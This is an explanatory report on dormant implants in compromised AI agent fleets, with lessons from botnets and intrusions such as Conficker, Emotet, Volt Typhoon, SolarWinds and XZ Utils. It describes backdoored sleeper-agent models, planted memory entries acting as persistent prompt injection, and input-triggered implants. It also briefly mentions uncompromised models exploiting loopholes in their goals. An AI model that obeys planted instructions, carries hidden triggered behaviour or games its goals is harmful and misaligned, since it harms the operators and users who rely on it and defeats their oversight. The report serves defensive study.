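# Installed but Dormant Capabilities in Compromised AI Agent Fleets

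## What is an installed but dormant capability?

An installed but dormant capability is something that a person has put on a computer system without authority and that could do harm there but is not yet in use. For example, an intruder copies a program onto a company's server in January. Each day the program compares the date with one written in its code, and it does nothing until the two match in June. It then deletes the company's files. The older name for such a program is a logic bomb. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the term covers any code that someone deliberately puts into software to do harm once certain conditions hold.

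Placement is the copying in January. Dormancy is the months in which the program could act but does not. The trigger is the date in June, and activation is the moment the deletion begins. Dwell time, by contrast, is how long an intruder is present before anyone notices. If an administrator finds the program in April, the dwell time is about three months and activation never happens.

Real intervals can be much longer. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Socket, a software-security company, had found nine harmful packages that one user published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, a public library of code for Microsoft's .NET platform. One package acted at once, but others contained code that would start crashing database applications only after dates in August 2027 and November 2028. Developers had downloaded the nine packages 9,488 times. All nine also worked as advertised, so a developer who tested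 a delayed package in 2024 would have seen a working database tool. Socket pointed out that many of these developers would have changed projects or employers by 2027, leaving nobody at hand to connect the crashes with the installation.

### Agents and fleets

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its outputs can run programs, change files or send messages. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools. How much a dormant capability matters depends largely on those tools. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the same hidden rule may produce only suspicious text in a chat window but destroy data when the model has a command line and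 cloud credentials.

A fleet is a set of agents that share something an attacker could alter once: model weights, software packages, a memory store, credentials or an update channel. Two agents that read the same settings file are enough to form a small fleet. A hundred agents with separate models, memories and keys are not a fleet, because an attacker would have to target each one separately. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public security knowledge base, a malicious configuration change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration.

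An attacker can therefore reach a whole fleet without a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). Matsuoka describes three routes. An attacker can tamper with a common component before its release, write into shared memory after release, or have one agent infect the next. Only the last route requires copying between agents. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but in the evidence Matsuoka reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, no public case progressed from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many agents.

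### Where a foothold can sit

A foothold is any retained means of access or influence. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, groups the ways of keeping one under "persistence", which means keeping access through restarts, password changes and other interruptions. Its examples include added accounts and keys, altered programs and new startup entries. These are all found in the host software or credentials, which any computer system has.

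Agents add two more places where a capability can lie dormant, persistent state and model weights. Persistent state is what an agent keeps between sessions, including memory, instruction files, installed skills, settings and scheduled tasks. MITRE D3FEND's *Memory* entry covers attackers who plant entries there so that they carry over into later conversations. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. Weights can hold a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that behaves normally in training and testing until the trigger appears.

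Matsuoka calls an implant "durable" if it survives clearing the agent's current context. By this test, an email whose malicious instructions sway an agent during one conversation is not yet a foothold, but it becomes one once the agent copies those instructions into memory.

| Place | Example of a foothold | What a defender can observe before activation |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | An altered package or a new startup entry | Unexpected or changed files, installation records, and code that an analyst can read |
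| Credentials | A stolen password, or a key the intruder added | An added key appears in the account's list of keys. A stolen copy changes nothing on the system, though it may turn up in leaked data |
| Persistent state | A planted memory entry, instruction file or scheduled task | Readable text, and a history of edits if the operator keeps one. The wording may resemble an ordinary preference |
| Model weights | A backdoor from tampered training data, or a substituted checkpoint | A mismatch with a trusted original, if one exists. Otherwise only numbers with no readable rule, and normal behaviour |

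Cleaning one place leaves the others unchanged, so an operator who replaces a backdoored model still has the planted memory. Comparing a checkpoint with a trusted original reveals changes made after publication, but it misses tampering during the publisher's own training because the two copies will match.

### Who controls the trigger

Sometimes the attacker activates the capability with a remote command. *Sleeper Cells in Telecommunications Networks*, from the mobile operators' trade body, the GSMA, describes implants deep inside phone networks that open no network ports, produce no visible traffic and respond only to a special signal from their operator. The GSMA calls this "pre-positioning", although it says the intruders want lasting access to gather intelligence, not to cause disruption. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean gaining and keeping access now for possible disruptive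 use later. A remote command lets the attacker decide when to activate the implant, or whether to activate it at all. But the signal has to travel to the implant, and a defender may be monitoring the route.

A time-based trigger needs no further action from the attacker. Once the NuGet packages were on a developer's machine, their code would have activated on the set dates even if the publisher had lost interest or gone to prison. But a defender who finds a fixed date in the code learns how much time remains before it activates.

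If a dormant capability has an input trigger, anyone who can put the right content in front of the agent can activate it, even unknowingly. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies always-on personal agents and the instructions that outsiders can leave in them. In one of its constructed scenarios, the agent's owner makes a routine request, the agent retrieves a planted note to answer it, and the owner has unknowingly set off the attack. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the agent's own background loop brings up the stored item and cases where something outside the agent, such as a scheduler, does.

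Events in the environment can also trigger a dormant capability, even when the event is a sound security practice such as withdrawing a departing employee's access. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, wrote code that would lock every user out of the network if the company disabled his account. According to the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, the code was in place by 4 August 2019. On 9 September, the company put Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. Withdrawing his access triggered the lockout, which affected thousands of users around the world.

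Matsuoka combines all of these into one conditional rule. The system in effect checks a condition, T, that depends on four things: the current input, the surroundings (such as documents and tool descriptions), the stored memory, and the software around the model. It follows a benign policy when T = 0 and a malicious one when T = 1. Testing a model alone in a chat window varies only the current input, so Matsuoka argues that such testing cannot certify the same model inside an agent.

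The rule also distinguishes the implant from the trigger. An implant may stay inert permanently if its trigger never arrives, and the trigger may do nothing on a clean system. Someone who did not place the implant could discover the trigger and use it, so a defender cannot assume the trigger will stay secret.

### What the term leaves out

An unpatched vulnerability is a mistake in software. Nobody put it there to use later, and an attacker who wants to benefit still has to break in. Vulnerabilities matter to this subject mainly as a way of achieving placement. (A flaw that someone inserts on purpose, to return through it, is a foothold.)

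An unused permission also differs from a dormant capability, because someone with authority granted it. In Matsuoka's model, large-scale harm requires both an implant and, separately, the authority to act. Deleting an agent's unused permissions therefore limits the damage a dormant implant can do, but doesn't remove the implant. However, MITRE ATT&CK includes a technique in which an intruder adds roles to a cloud account they control. These roles look just like ones an administrator assigned, and only a record of who approved each role can distinguish them.

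Models also have abilities that they do not show in their normal work. A model used to summarise email may be able to write attack software because its general training covered programming. That ability has no hidden condition, and a plain request may be enough to bring it out. A backdoor, by contrast, ties a particular behaviour to a particular trigger, and asking for the behaviour directly may not reveal it.

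Malware that acts at once has no dormant period, but a single package can combine immediate malware with malware that lies dormant briefly. Sharp7Extend, the NuGet package that did not wait for 2027, targeted software for industrial controllers. It began crashing applications at random straight after installation, and after a delay of 30 to 90 minutes it also made most commands to the controllers fail silently. The length of a delay matters relative to the checks a system passes before people trust it. An hour is enough to outlast a ten-minute test, while a three-year delay would outlast nearly any test.

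### Boundary cases

A stolen password that nobody has used is a foothold from the day of the theft, because it is a retained means of access. It is not an installed capability, because the thief has put nothing on the system it opens, and a search of that system would find nothing. Such footholds can last for years. In 2024 thieves took data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that most of the passwords came from earlier malware infections, some as old as 2020, SecurityWeek reported. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, and its figure does not show how many of these credentials thieves hold. Changing a password removes any foothold it gives,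 so defenders can do this without knowing whether it was stolen.

A legitimate remote-administration tool is harder to judge because many people install such tools by choice. In a close parallel, someone used a compromised publishing credential on 17 February 2026 to release a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that had become very popular in the preceding months (The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the incident as low in severity and describes OpenClaw as "not malicious", but adds that nobody had authorised its installation. Cline's maintainers withdrew the release after about eight hours.

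The low rating is fair as a judgement of the code, but OpenClaw still meets the definition of a dormant capability on any machine where it sat unused. The definition depends on authority and possible harm, not the program's quality. OpenClaw can create, edit and delete files on its host, and its sandbox is off by default, according to the documentation that Matsuoka examined. A scanner that looks for malicious code would have found nothing to flag, but checking the machine's software against a list of approved software would have revealed OpenClaw.

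Training can also accidentally produce a harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. NIST's notice lists models with intentionally placed backdoors as one risk and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models, such as exploiting loopholes in their stated goals, as another. An accidental behaviour is not an installed capability as defined here, because nobody placed it and nobody holds its trigger, but it could look identical to a backdoor from the outside. Methods that examine a model's behaviour or internals apply to both, but a search for a culprit or a moment of tampering would find nothing for an accidental behaviour. If an outsider later discovers the condition that triggers the behaviour, the case resembles an unpatched vulnerability.

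### Three detection tasks

Defenders can try to detect the capability when it is installed, while it is dormant, or when it is activated. Success at one stage is not evidence of success at another.

Catching placement means noticing a change as it happens, such as a new release, an added key or an edit to an agent's memory. The defender can ask who authorised the change, but has only one chance to catch it as it happens. The tampered Cline release was discovered within hours, which protected people who had not yet installed it, but anyone who already had it still needed to look for OpenClaw and remove it.

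Finding a dormant foothold means searching a system where nothing suspicious is happening. This can work: Socket exposed the NuGet packages almost two years before the first of their trigger dates. Socket did so by reading code, a method that also works for host software but not for model weights. A defender can repeat the search for as long as the dormancy lasts, but most of what it examines is harmless, so the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags) is important. At a rate of 1%, a detector run over 100,000 harmless memory entries would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

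Defenders can catch activation only if they recognise the first harmful steps quickly enough to stop the rest. The amount of warning depends on the trigger. For implants that respond to a network signal, MITRE ATT&CK's *Traffic Signaling* entry advises defenders to look for a burst of failed connection attempts, followed shortly by a firewall change or a newly listening program, and then by a successful connection. That pattern can alert them while the operator is still getting in. A timed trigger produces no such pattern, and neither did the disabling of Lu's account, where the first outward sign was the lockout itself.

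## What do botnets show about infecting first and acting later?

*Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, a 2021 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, defines a botnet as a network of compromised computers that an operator can control remotely and in a coordinated way, usually without the owners' knowledge. After infection (the placement), each machine checks a command channel for instructions at intervals and may receive none for weeks or years. An instruction (the trigger) can reach a very large number of machines within hours. The best-known botnets were made up of PCs, routers and television boxes, not AI agents, but their history shows how defenders have coped with large numbers of dormant footholds under one person's control.

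An operator who infects machines first doesn't have to decide how to use them, and can sell access to them instead. Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and later became a service that many other criminals used to install their own malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. Its customers included the distributors of Ryuk ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

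Waiting also lets the operator choose targets from the machines already infected. A worm spreads to whatever machines are vulnerable, which may include a family's laptop and a defence ministry's network. A large botnet also takes weeks to build, and visible misuse in the first days would lead owners to clean their machines while the botnet was still small.

### Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw in Windows that let an attacker run code on some machines over a network without a password. About four weeks later an unknown author released Conficker, a worm that used the flaw to infect unpatched computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing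 a monitoring system run by the research institute SRI, and by nine the next morning this had risen to 115,000 an hour.

A second version of the worm, released on 29 December, also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. News emerged in early January that the worm had infected computers at the UK Ministry of Defence. A year after the first release, somewhere between five and thirteen million computers carried one of the two early versions.

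Yet the worm did almost nothing with the machines it infected. It had no built-in task such as sending spam. Each day, every infected machine generated the same list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the list too, and needed to register only one domain on it to reach the whole botnet. The machines accepted only code carrying the author's cryptographic signature, so a stranger who registered a domain first could receive their requests but could not easily send them commands or a removal tool.

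To disrupt this command channel, researchers took the worm's code apart and reproduced the calculation, so they could list the domains for future days and register or block them before the author did. The security company FireEye had tried this against a spam botnet called Srizbi in late 2008. It worked for about two weeks, until the money ran short and Srizbi's operators regained control. Piscitello (2010) recounts in *Conficker Summary and Review* that a small firm, Support Intelligence, at first registered 500 Conficker domains a day at its own expense. Piscitello worked for ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. In February 2009, ICANN, Microsoft, the companies that run the main domain registries and several researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, and ICANN waived its fees. By the time the group announced itself on 12 February, it held every Conficker domain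 for the next ten days.

Within weeks, the author responded with Conficker C, which drew its daily list from 50,000 domains spread over more than 100 registries. Most of these were national registries with their own laws and procedures, and some would not block a domain without a court order. The longer list was also more likely to include the addresses of real websites. Even the earlier versions' shorter list had included a Southwest Airlines address, which infected machines were due to contact on 13 March. The airline redirected the address to avoid a flood of traffic.

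Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains each day. If each machine picked its 500 at random, one domain that the defenders missed would have reached about 1% of the machines that day. Under the earlier versions, it could have reached nearly all of them. The long list was therefore a poor way to issue orders, and some members of the Working Group suspected it was a decoy meant to exhaust them. They worried more about another new feature, which let infected machines pass updates directly to one another without using a domain.

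The code also set 1 April 2009 as the date when Conficker C would begin contacting the new list. Much of the press treated this as the day of an attack, and the American television programme *60 Minutes* ran a segment on the threat. The date was a time trigger for a new way of looking for instructions, not for an attack. Members of the Working Group knew this and did not expect a catastrophe. They were more concerned about the botnet that C might create, because nearly a million machines had upgraded to C from the earlier versions. Some of those upgrades followed two mistakes, on 10 and 17 March, when the group failed to register a domain it should have caught.

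The group had blocked all the domains, and on 1 April the botnet carried on as before. About a week later, Conficker's author used the other route. Conficker E spread from machine to machine and installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, which frightened people into paying to remove infections they did not have. (The Rendon Group dates its release to 7 or 8 April. Piscitello's table gives 1 April, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of activity the Working Group saw that day.) The new version was set to delete itself on 3 May and leave Conficker C in place, which suggested to analysts that the author had rented the botnet out for a month. Close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program at $50 to $100 each, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million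 scheme.

The Working Group considers keeping the botnet out of its author's hands its greatest success, and the author had sent no further update as of the Rendon Group's account. But according to the same account, the author did not seem to try very hard, and publicity may have been the real deterrent. There is good evidence that blocking cut off most of the machines, but nobody outside the operation knows whether a larger attack was planned.

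The group said its greatest failure was that the machines stayed infected. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still carrying Conficker six years later, long after its operators had abandoned it. They could find no visible effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers. Owners seemed to be removing Conficker more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers.

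### Mirai

Mirai followed a much shorter course. It infected embedded and internet-connected devices, which its operators used to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections and its attacks over seven months. The public learned of Mirai from the damage it caused. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* (2017), it became notorious in September 2016 for attacks on a security blogger's site and the hosting company OVH, and in October it disrupted internet service for many people on the US East Coast.

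Mirai was far smaller than Conficker but did more visible harm in its first months, so a botnet's size is a poor guide to how soon its operator will use it. More than two months passed between the first Conficker infections and the formal launch of the defenders' group. The defenders could use that time only because Conficker's author was not yet doing much.

### BADBOX 2.0

Conficker and Mirai infected clean machines, but many BADBOX 2.0 devices were already infected by the time buyers finished setting them up. The FBI warned that criminals either put the malware on the devices before sale or hid it in apps that buyers had to download during setup, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns Smart Home Users of Badbox 2.0 Botnet Threat*. The products included TV streaming boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems, most of them made in China.

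If malware is on a device from the start, defenders lose one of their better tools, which is recording the state of a new device and watching for changes. The buyer will see no changes, and there may be no trusted original to compare the device with.

Google, which sued the people behind BADBOX 2.0, says the operation compromised over 10 million devices. All of them ran the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, has redirected traffic from nearly 3 million devices to its own servers since March 2025. Google's figure covers every device the operation compromised, whereas Shadowserver can count only devices that contact servers it controls.

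BADBOX 2.0's operators actively used it for large-scale advertising fraud. They also sold or gave away access to the infected devices for other crimes, and criminals could route their traffic through the devices' home internet connections. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that the people running another botnet, Kimwolf, had shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. If the screenshot was genuine, people who had not infected these devices could have commanded them.

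BADBOX 3.0, the successor to BADBOX 2.0, appeared within about a year and a half of the 2.0 disclosure. HUMAN, the security company that had exposed BADBOX 2.0, announced in November 2026 that it had disrupted the new version, which at its peak generated about 40 billion fraudulent advertising requests a day. That figure measures activity, not the number of devices. HUMAN expects the operators to adapt again, according to ThreatRoundup (2026), a security news summary site.

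### What an idle botnet gives away

A botnet that waits for remote commands usually still produces network traffic, because its machines have to keep checking for those commands. Defenders use this traffic by sinkholing it, or redirecting it to a server they run. Every time a Conficker machine contacted a sinkholed domain, the server logged its internet address and the time. Defenders can use such records to warn network owners for years. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes daily reports to network owners about VPNFilter, malware that infects routers and similar devices, from May 2018 until at least February 2022. That the reports continued for so long also suggests that owners are slow to act on them.

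Researchers can also detect infected machines scanning for new victims. Conficker machines did this partly by trying addresses at random, and some of those attempts reached a "network telescope", a range of unused addresses where researchers record incoming traffic. CAIDA, a research group that studies internet traffic, reports that its telescope caught a significant fraction of Conficker's random scans. Researchers can also look for the servers that operators use to control botnets. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, found 14,952 of these in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. Finding a server does not show how many machines it controls or what they will do next.

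Even the number of infected machines is hard to establish. Internet providers often give the same computer a new address every few days, so one machine can be counted many times. The Conficker sinkholes recorded 223 million different addresses in 2009, though probably fewer than 15 million computers were infected. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses hour by hour. Counts can also be too low, because a company firewall that blocks outgoing traffic hides the infected machines behind it.

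Researchers cannot learn an operator's intentions from the logs. An infected machine checks in the same way whether it is waiting to send spam or to attack a power company. Researchers had Conficker's code and could watch millions of its machines, but they still could not agree on whether it was a criminal rental business, a state's weapon, a test of their defences or a distraction. They also could not have told from the check-ins alone when the operators gave up, because abandoned machines keep checking in.

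Sinkholing is harder in a peer-to-peer botnet such as Conficker C, whose machines pass commands among themselves, because there is no short list of domains to seize. Even so, the security company CrowdStrike and its partners sinkholed Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet, in an operation that the US Justice Department announced on 1 September 2026, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

### Emotet and KV

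Blocking a command channel leaves the malware where it is. In two later operations the authorities went further and removed it.

In January 2021 police forces from several countries took control of Emotet's servers. According to an FBI affidavit, about 1.6 million computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States, appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. Police then replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers were already programmed to download updates from Emotet, so they downloaded the police file, which cut them off from the criminals. Police could do this because they controlled the working servers. The Conficker defenders controlled only the domains, and machines infected with Conficker would have rejected an unsigned file.

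German police had set their module to uninstall Emotet later, at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by each computer's own clock. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that the operation cleared the remaining infections. The module was a program with a time trigger, installed on computers whose owners mostly did not know about it. However, it falls outside the definition of a dormant capability because the police had legal authority and its only task was to remove malware.

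The U.S. Department of Justice stated that the police file did not deal with other malware on the machine, so everything that Emotet had already delivered stayed in place. A computer could lose Emotet on 25 April and still carry a program that one of Emotet's customers had installed the year before. The file also did nothing about passwords that the criminals had already copied. When the FBI deleted another botnet's malware, Qakbot, in August 2023, it also obtained the operators' records of more than 700,000 past infections. Shadowserver passed on parts of that data so that network owners could investigate what else might be on the infected machines.

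The KV botnet was much smaller. It consisted of home and small-office routers that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, used to hide the origin of its attacks on other targets. In December 2023, US authorities acting under a court order deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled them. The US Department of Justice announced the operation in January 2024 in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

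The deletion removed the malware, but the protection against reinfection lasted only until someone restarted the router, which people do routinely. The weakness that had let the hackers in also remained. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates from their manufacturers, so the FBI urged owners to replace them.

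## Why do intruders hold access for years without using it?

Volt Typhoon used the KV routers to disguise its route into other networks, including those of American power, water, transport and communications companies. US agencies found that the group had been inside some of these networks for years but had done very little there. They concluded that it was keeping the access for a future crisis or war. Other intruders wait for different reasons, such as to choose the few victims worth attacking or to outlast an investigation.

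### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory with agencies from four other countries, titled *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Much of it describes what the US agencies saw when they responded to break-ins. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had compromised the IT networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The victims were in the continental United States and in US territories including Guam. In some of their networks, investigators found signs that the group had kept access for at least five years.

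The Volt Typhoon intruders rarely ran malware once inside. They mostly logged in with valid accounts and used the administrative tools already on the system, a practice called "living off the land". They therefore had access to systems more often than they had capabilities installed on them, and a scan for malicious files would have found little.

Once it had working accounts, the group did little except study the network and renew its access. At one victim, it probably copied the central database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. At another, it copied the database twice in nine months. Security companies also reported that the group went quiet after stealing credentials and did not take other data. But it showed an interest in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. In one confirmed case,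 it reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

The agencies inferred the group's purpose from this behaviour. They argued that its choice of targets and its conduct did not fit ordinary espionage, in which an intruder would be expected to take information. They assessed "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt OT. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, with only medium confidence. The public cannot check all the evidence. In testimony to a US House committee, former NSA official Joyce (2024, *Joyce Written Statement*) credited the discovery to foreign intelligence combined with private companies' insights.

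This behaviour would also fit a state that wanted the access mainly as a threat. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that China built its hacking operations both for leverage in peacetime and for havoc during conflict. Intruders with either aim would need to get in and stay in, so they would look alike until a crisis came.

China denies responsibility. Its foreign ministry dismissed the 2023 warning as disinformation, and in April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center attributed the activity to a criminal ransomware group. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that American participants in a private meeting in Geneva had taken remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission linked to US support for Taiwan. China has not confirmed that account.

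Accounts differ on how much access Volt Typhoon still has. Kristina Walter of the NSA told a New York conference in 2025 that the group was "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure, The Record reported. Dragos, a security company that has investigated several of the break-ins, found that the group kept attacking US utilities through 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos also warned that some breaches may never be discovered.

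CISA's statements in 2026 are closer to Dragos's view. In April, CISA and foreign partners warned that Volt Typhoon and similar groups were working through networks of hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). In May, CISA warned on a new web page that Chinese hackers had already placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure, which they could use to "disrupt and destroy" OT, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On the same page, CISA tells operators to assume that intruders will have some access to their control networks in a conflict, Cybersecurity Dive reported, though this planning assumption doesn't establish that any particular utility has an intruder. CISA also published guidance on physically isolating vital systems so that essential services can continue during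 an attack.

The newest evidence comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. In October, Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the lab had notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms providers, defence contractors, and water and energy organisations. Volt Typhoon had used short-lived chains of hijacked devices since late 2023, and relied on them more heavily after the authorities disrupted the KV botnet. It could build a new chain in under two minutes. The lab's lead researcher cautioned that its observations were incomplete. Unnamed sources cited by DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, said that US Energy Department facilities were also affected. None of these accounts describes a disruption that the group has caused.

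### Choosing a few targets from many victims

Volt Typhoon picked its victims before breaking in, but an attacker who tampers with widely used software can infect everyone who installs it and choose targets afterwards. The attacker first delivers a small program that reports back from each machine (the first stage) and later sends more powerful tools to selected machines (the second stage).

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that businesses and governments use to manage their networks. According to the company's *An investigative update of the cyberattack* (May 2021), intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months when they practised inserting code into Orion in October 2019. Versions released between March and June 2020 contained their backdoor.

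The SolarWinds backdoor stayed dormant for at least two weeks after installation. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that the attackers then spent about a month selecting victims and preparing tools for them, and began working inside the chosen networks as early as May. In June they removed their code from SolarWinds' build system, perhaps because they already had enough interesting targets. Microsoft thinks they kept the second-stage tools separate from the backdoor because they considered the backdoor too valuable to lose if a victim discovered the tools.

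Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. Most of the rest saw no further activity. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, but CISA (2021), in a joint statement with other agencies, had also reported follow-on activity at far fewer than 18,000 customers. By then, CISA and the other agencies had identified fewer than ten US government agencies among those victims, and they judged that the intruders were probably Russian and were gathering intelligence.

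The attackers who compromised CCleaner, a popular PC-cleaning program, in 2017 were more selective still. They altered its installer, which 2.27 million customers downloaded, according to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018). Avast is a security company that bought CCleaner's developer, Piriform, after the attackers broke in. The first stage of the malware collected each computer's name and lists of its installed and running programs. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* analyses records from the attackers' server, which show that 1,646,536 PCs contacted it and 40 received the second stage. Those 40 belonged to technology and telecoms companies.

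The table's last column gives the random sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one selected victim.

| Case | First stage | Second stage | Ratio | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, by customer downloads | Up to 18,000 | Fewer than 100 | About 1 in 180 (0.56%), if both figures are at their limits | About 530 customers |
| CCleaner, by downloads | 2.27 million | 40 | About 1 in 57,000 (0.0018%) | About 164,000 PCs |
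| CCleaner, by PCs that contacted the server | 1,646,536 | 40 | About 1 in 41,000 (0.0024%) | About 119,000 PCs |

Carefully examining one affected copy could reveal the first stage, because every affected copy carries the same alteration. But a random sample is a poor way to find the second stage. If an investigator had checked a random 1,000 of the PCs that contacted the CCleaner server, the chance of including any of the 40 with the second stage would have been about 2.4%.

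A large sample can also mislead if it is not random. About 30% of CCleaner users also ran Avast's security software, which gave the company data from their machines. According to Avast's *Clarifying what happened and outlining our next steps in protecting CCleaner customers*, the company concluded from this data that the second stage had never activated. A random 30% sample would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 40 PCs where it had. Avast's customers were probably unrepresentative, because the attackers wanted machines inside large companies, which may well have used other security products. Avast's software may also have been present on some of the 40 PCs but failed to detect the activation.

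The true number emerged gradually from the attackers' own records. Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined a server database covering about four days in September. More than 700,000 machines had reported in, and just over 20 had received the second stage. Earlier records were lost when the database crashed, but Avast obtained the attackers' backup with help from US law enforcement. Even then, 40 hours of records were missing. The two organisations with the most affected PCs were no longer on the target list when the authorities took the server down, so a defender who relied on the final list would have missed them. Avast suspects that the attackers removed them after delivering the second stage.

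The same arithmetic would apply to a fleet of AI agents. If 10,000 agents installed one altered package and the attacker followed up on ten, a random check of 100 agents would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten. The operator would do better to start with the agents that have the most valuable access, and to check every agent for the altered package.

### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is malware that suspected Chinese hackers have used to spy on American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. Google's security staff reported in *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram et al., 2025) that the hackers went undetected for an average of 393 days. The hackers favoured network appliances, which often cannot run security software and which many organisations do not list or monitor. Many victims had deleted the logs from the time of the break-in before anyone started looking, so investigators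 could not establish how the hackers got in.

Those 393 days are dwell time rather than dormancy, because the intruders were reading key employees' emails and copying files. However, they typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others as backups, so parts of the same intrusion could lie idle while another part was in use.

One sample was dormant in the strict sense, because it was set not to contact the attackers' server until a date several months ahead. The intruders had placed it on an internal server after the victim began investigating them. Yoder and colleagues take this as a sign that the intruders were watching the response and adapting to it. The delay would have kept this copy hidden during an investigation that relied on spotting suspicious network traffic. As with Conficker C, the date was when the malware would start requesting instructions, so we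 can't infer from it what those instructions would have been.

### Two footholds found before use

In 2024 a software engineer exposed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a maintainer. Two releases, in February and March of that year, contained hidden code that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on some systems through their remote-login service.

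Andres Freund, who worked at Microsoft, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to tampered code in XZ Utils, which slowed the computer even when its remote trigger was not in use. He published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March, about five weeks after the first tampered release. By then the code had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly reported any use of the trigger.

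The other case involved an insider. Fannie Mae, the US mortgage-finance company, dismissed a contractor named Rajendrasinh Makwana on 24 October 2008 but left his computer access open for several more hours. According to prosecutors, he used that time to hide code in a routine maintenance program that would have begun destroying data on about 4,000 servers on 31 January 2009. Another engineer came across the code on 29 October, and Fannie Mae removed it. A jury convicted Makwana in 2010.

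In both cases, someone who knew what normal looked like made the discovery by investigating something odd, not by searching for dormant capabilities. The Fannie Mae program was readable, and the XZ Utils backdoor caused a measurable delay that led Freund to the code. An implant with no side effects, in a place nobody has reason to read, would leave neither kind of clue.

### How far the known cases generalise

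We know about these cases because someone discovered them, and undiscovered cases may be different. If the XZ backdoor had been faster, Freund might never have looked for it. The record therefore probably overrepresents flawed implants and implants in places where experts happened to be working. Averages such as BRICKSTORM's 393 days have the same problem, because they leave out intrusions that are still undetected, however long those have lasted.

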